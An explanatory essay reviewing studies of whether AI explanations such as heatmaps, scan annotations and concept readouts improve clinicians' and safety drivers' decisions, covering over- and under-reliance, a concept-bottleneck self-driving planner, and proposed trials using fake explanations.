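One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, which is less dense in old people, instead of the lungs. With heatmaps, the clinicians regained only 2.3 of the 11.3 points they had lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this difference was not significant. They still did much worse than they would have with no model, even though they could see a sign that something was wrong.

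Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. A coloured collarbone doesn't show that the model is estimating the patient's age, and a busy doctor could easily mistake it for the usual blur of a heatmap. The explanation "The score is high because this patient looks over 80" would probably have been easier to reject. Each clinician also saw too few cases to have much chance of noticing that the model kept diagnosing pneumonia in old people.

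### Whether doctors resist wrong advice

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In a summary for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe writes that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians and that they did best with the prediction alone.

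The 2025 preprint doesn't establish the second claim, though it may be true. The prediction alone raised the share of correct first guesses by 25.8 percentage points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better, so the difference could be due to chance.

The claim about wrong advice has a different weakness. Bad advice could hardly have lowered the doctors' scores, however often they followed it, because their first guess without help was right only 11.5% of the time, and a doctor who swaps one wrong answer for another loses no accuracy. The doctors also ignored a lot of good advice. The network was right in about 79% of cases, yet with its help the doctors' first guess was right in only about 33%, and at least one of their three guesses was right in about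 60%.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects people. The students were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the network was right. The order of the steps may also matter. Doctors who saw the network's prediction and a written explanation before making their own diagnosis were 19 percentage points more likely to be right only when the network was right than doctors who diagnosed first. But each of the study's eight groups had only about 19 doctors, so the difference is three or four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's.

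*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) didn't test explanations, but its results suggest that doctors may not learn from experience to recognise an unreliable model. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, and saw each outcome immediately. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

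They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. Following the label had kept them from seeing the evidence against it. A physician who treats 27 of 30 patients sees only three untreated ones, too few to show how patients do without the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't notice that either. Real doctors get slower and less complete feedback, but they also have more information about each patient than a label.

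### When people reject good advice

When doctors read brain scans, relying too little on the model seems to do more harm than relying on it too much. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 people from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes the version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, where 50 of the participants were radiologists and the AI advice was right in 80% of cases.

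Rejecting correct advice hurt readers' performance more than following wrong advice did, partly because the advice was correct on 40 of the 50 scans and wrong on only ten. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved performance, particularly on scans with bleeding that was hard to see.

How much the annotations themselves help is less clear. Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise an unaided accuracy of 80% to about 88%. But this compares annotated advice with no AI, so much of the improvement may come from the prediction, and it excludes cases where the advice was wrong.

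A smaller study suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy can come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

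Under-reliance also occurs outside brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans and heart traces. Participants diagnosed first and then saw the AI's advice, which raised their accuracy by only two points on average. Ignoring good advice was again more common and more harmful than following bad advice. A hospital that worried only about over-reliance could therefore make its doctors less accurate by teaching them to distrust the AI.

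### Concepts on a dashboard

Almost all of this evidence is medical. The most direct test for driving comes from *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, attached named concepts to an experimental motion planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes next.

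The original planner receives a list of objects around the car and considers 146 possible paths. For each path i, a deep network computes a list of numbers zᵢ that describes the scene and the path together. A final layer turns zᵢ into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car takes the path with the highest score. The planner learned to score paths from 80 hours of human driving.

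Kenny and colleagues removed the final layer and put two new pieces in its place:

score of path i = R(C(zᵢ))

C turns the numbers into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". R computes the path's score from those concept scores alone. The researchers trained C on labelled driving scenes, trained R to choose the same paths as the original planner, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The result, which they call CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), is a kind of concept bottleneck.

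In simulation, CW-Net drove about as well as the original planner, with differences of less than 1%, but the concepts it reported were right only 23% of the time on average. Because the car drives well despite these inaccurate concept scores, the scores probably carry information that their names don't describe, which is the leakage problem again. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. The scores do determine the path, but that doesn't show that the name on the dashboard matches what a score represents.

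The researchers then tested the system in a real car on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver could see a map of the detected objects, the planned path, and the concepts expressed as percentages.

In the first, the car kept stopping shortly before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars, the value fell and the car set off again. This episode used a different version of the system, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original planner without influencing the driving. The explanation was therefore post hoc, although moving the car gave some evidence that it was right.

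In the second, the car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle ahead. The team removed the cone and the car stopped in the same place, so the cone wasn't the cause.

The third episode is the only one in which the explanation clearly changed how the driver behaved. The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed and began switching on self-driving mode at lower speeds. Later analysis showed that the planner had no suitable information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car. Without the explanation, watching the car stop would have taught the driver to trust a planner that was unsafe around cyclists.

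To check the results on more people, Kenny and colleagues showed videos of the three episodes to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanation, and half were told only that the car had learned from human drivers. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who saw the explanation agreed less with the driver's mistaken first theory (3.37 against 5.46). The effect is big, but people will usually doubt a theory when an explanation contradicts it, whether or not the explanation is right.

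A fourth episode shows this. The car braked for no visible reason while "approaching stopped vehicle" was high, and the online participants who saw that explanation again agreed significantly less with the driver's first theory. Further analysis found that the real cause was a fault in the part of the software that proposes paths. The researchers left the episode out of the main results. They suggest that the explanation arguably helped them find the fault, even though it named the wrong cause.

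The road tests show that a display like this can be useful to a safety driver. But nobody asked the driver to predict what the car would do and counted how many predictions were right, so we can't tell from these tests how much the display improves drivers' predictions.

### Why the results differ

The more successful explanations gave people something they could check. An annotation on a brain scan marks a spot as blood, and a radiologist can look there and decide whether it is. This works even if the annotation is a poor account of how the network reached its output. The pneumonia heatmaps described the model rather than the scan, and the clinicians had no way to check that description. In the road tests, the team could test the explanation by removing the cone and driving the route again.

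Checking also takes knowledge. Lay people could read that a mole was asymmetrical, but they couldn't judge whether it was asymmetrical enough to matter. Less expert users often have the most to gain from a model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, which reports on an earlier X-ray study, suggests this is true of internal and emergency medicine doctors. But less expert users may also be the least able to notice a model's mistakes. In the skin study, lay people who were right only when the network was right had an accuracy of 65.8% without its help, compared with 72.5% for the other lay people.

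Explanations also take time to use. The safety driver became more careful between test runs, not in the seconds before reaching the cyclist. In the brain scan study, readers still had to look at what the annotations marked, so correct annotated advice saved them less than two seconds per scan, a difference that could have been due to chance. In an emergency like the one in Tempe, nobody would have had time to look at annotations.

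When a car stops with nothing in its way, the mistake is obvious and the driver wants to know why it happened, but a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia looks just like a right one. Explanations may therefore help engineers who already know about a failure more than doctors who have to discover it, which would fit the way researchers used heatmaps on the COVID-19 classifiers.

### Trust, satisfaction and small samples

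Many studies measure whether people like an explanation or trust the model more because of it. Dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave reasons. The systematic review that covers the neurosurgeons also describes 118 non-experts who preferred counterfactual images to LIME, and 97 clinicians who rated Grad-CAM highly for trust. None of these ratings shows that anyone made a better decision. Greater trust is good when the model is right, but in the skin study the people with the most persuasive explanations lost most when it was wrong.

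Some studies measure accuracy only on cases where the AI's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports a benefit, but an explanation that only made people more likely to follow the advice would also have improved accuracy on those cases.

The samples are also often small. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography study with six radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, divided 101 physicians into four groups of 23 to 30. If doctors' scores typically vary by 15 points around the average, comparing two groups of 25 can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, while the heatmap effects in Jabbour's trial were about two points.

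Developers of medical imaging tools rarely test whether explanations help people make better decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found two that showed explanations to users. None of the studies checked whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

### A trial with real, missing and fake explanations

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes comparing three groups. One would get only a prediction, the second would also get an explanation, and the third would get both plus a statement of uncertainty. A fourth group should get fake explanations, to separate the effect of the information in an explanation from its power to persuade. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers made fake explanations by shuffling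 the reasons for insulin doses. They gave these to clinicians without telling them about the shuffling, though only in ten cases.

The doctors would diagnose archived cases with known outcomes, so wrong advice could not hurt a patient. They would work during ordinary shifts, under the usual time pressure, and record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. The model would be wrong in a fifth of the cases. In some of those, the explanation would reveal the fault, for example with a heatmap centred on a ruler, and in others it would look sensible.

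Suppose doctors follow 40% of wrong advice when they see only the prediction, and a good explanation cuts this to 35%. Detecting the difference with 80% probability would take about 1,470 wrong-advice decisions per group. If each doctor read 50 cases, ten of them with wrong advice, the trial would need about 150 doctors per group. That number could rise to nearly 300, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. Such a trial would be large but not unreasonable, given that Jabbour's team recruited 457 clinicians.

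If real explanations reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, and fake ones didn't, hospitals would have a good reason to show real explanations to doctors. If fake explanations worked as well as real ones, the benefit would come from something other than their content, perhaps from making doctors slow down. If neither had any effect, hospitals could leave explanations to the engineers who look for faults.

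A similar test would suit driving. Researchers could show several hundred safety drivers recordings from a car, stop each recording just before the car acts, and ask what the car will do next. Some drivers would see the real concept readings, some would see readings from a different drive, and some would see none. The recordings would have to include failures that the concepts don't cover, such as the faulty path proposals in CW-Net's fourth episode, because in those cases a confident but wrong explanation could get somebody hurt.
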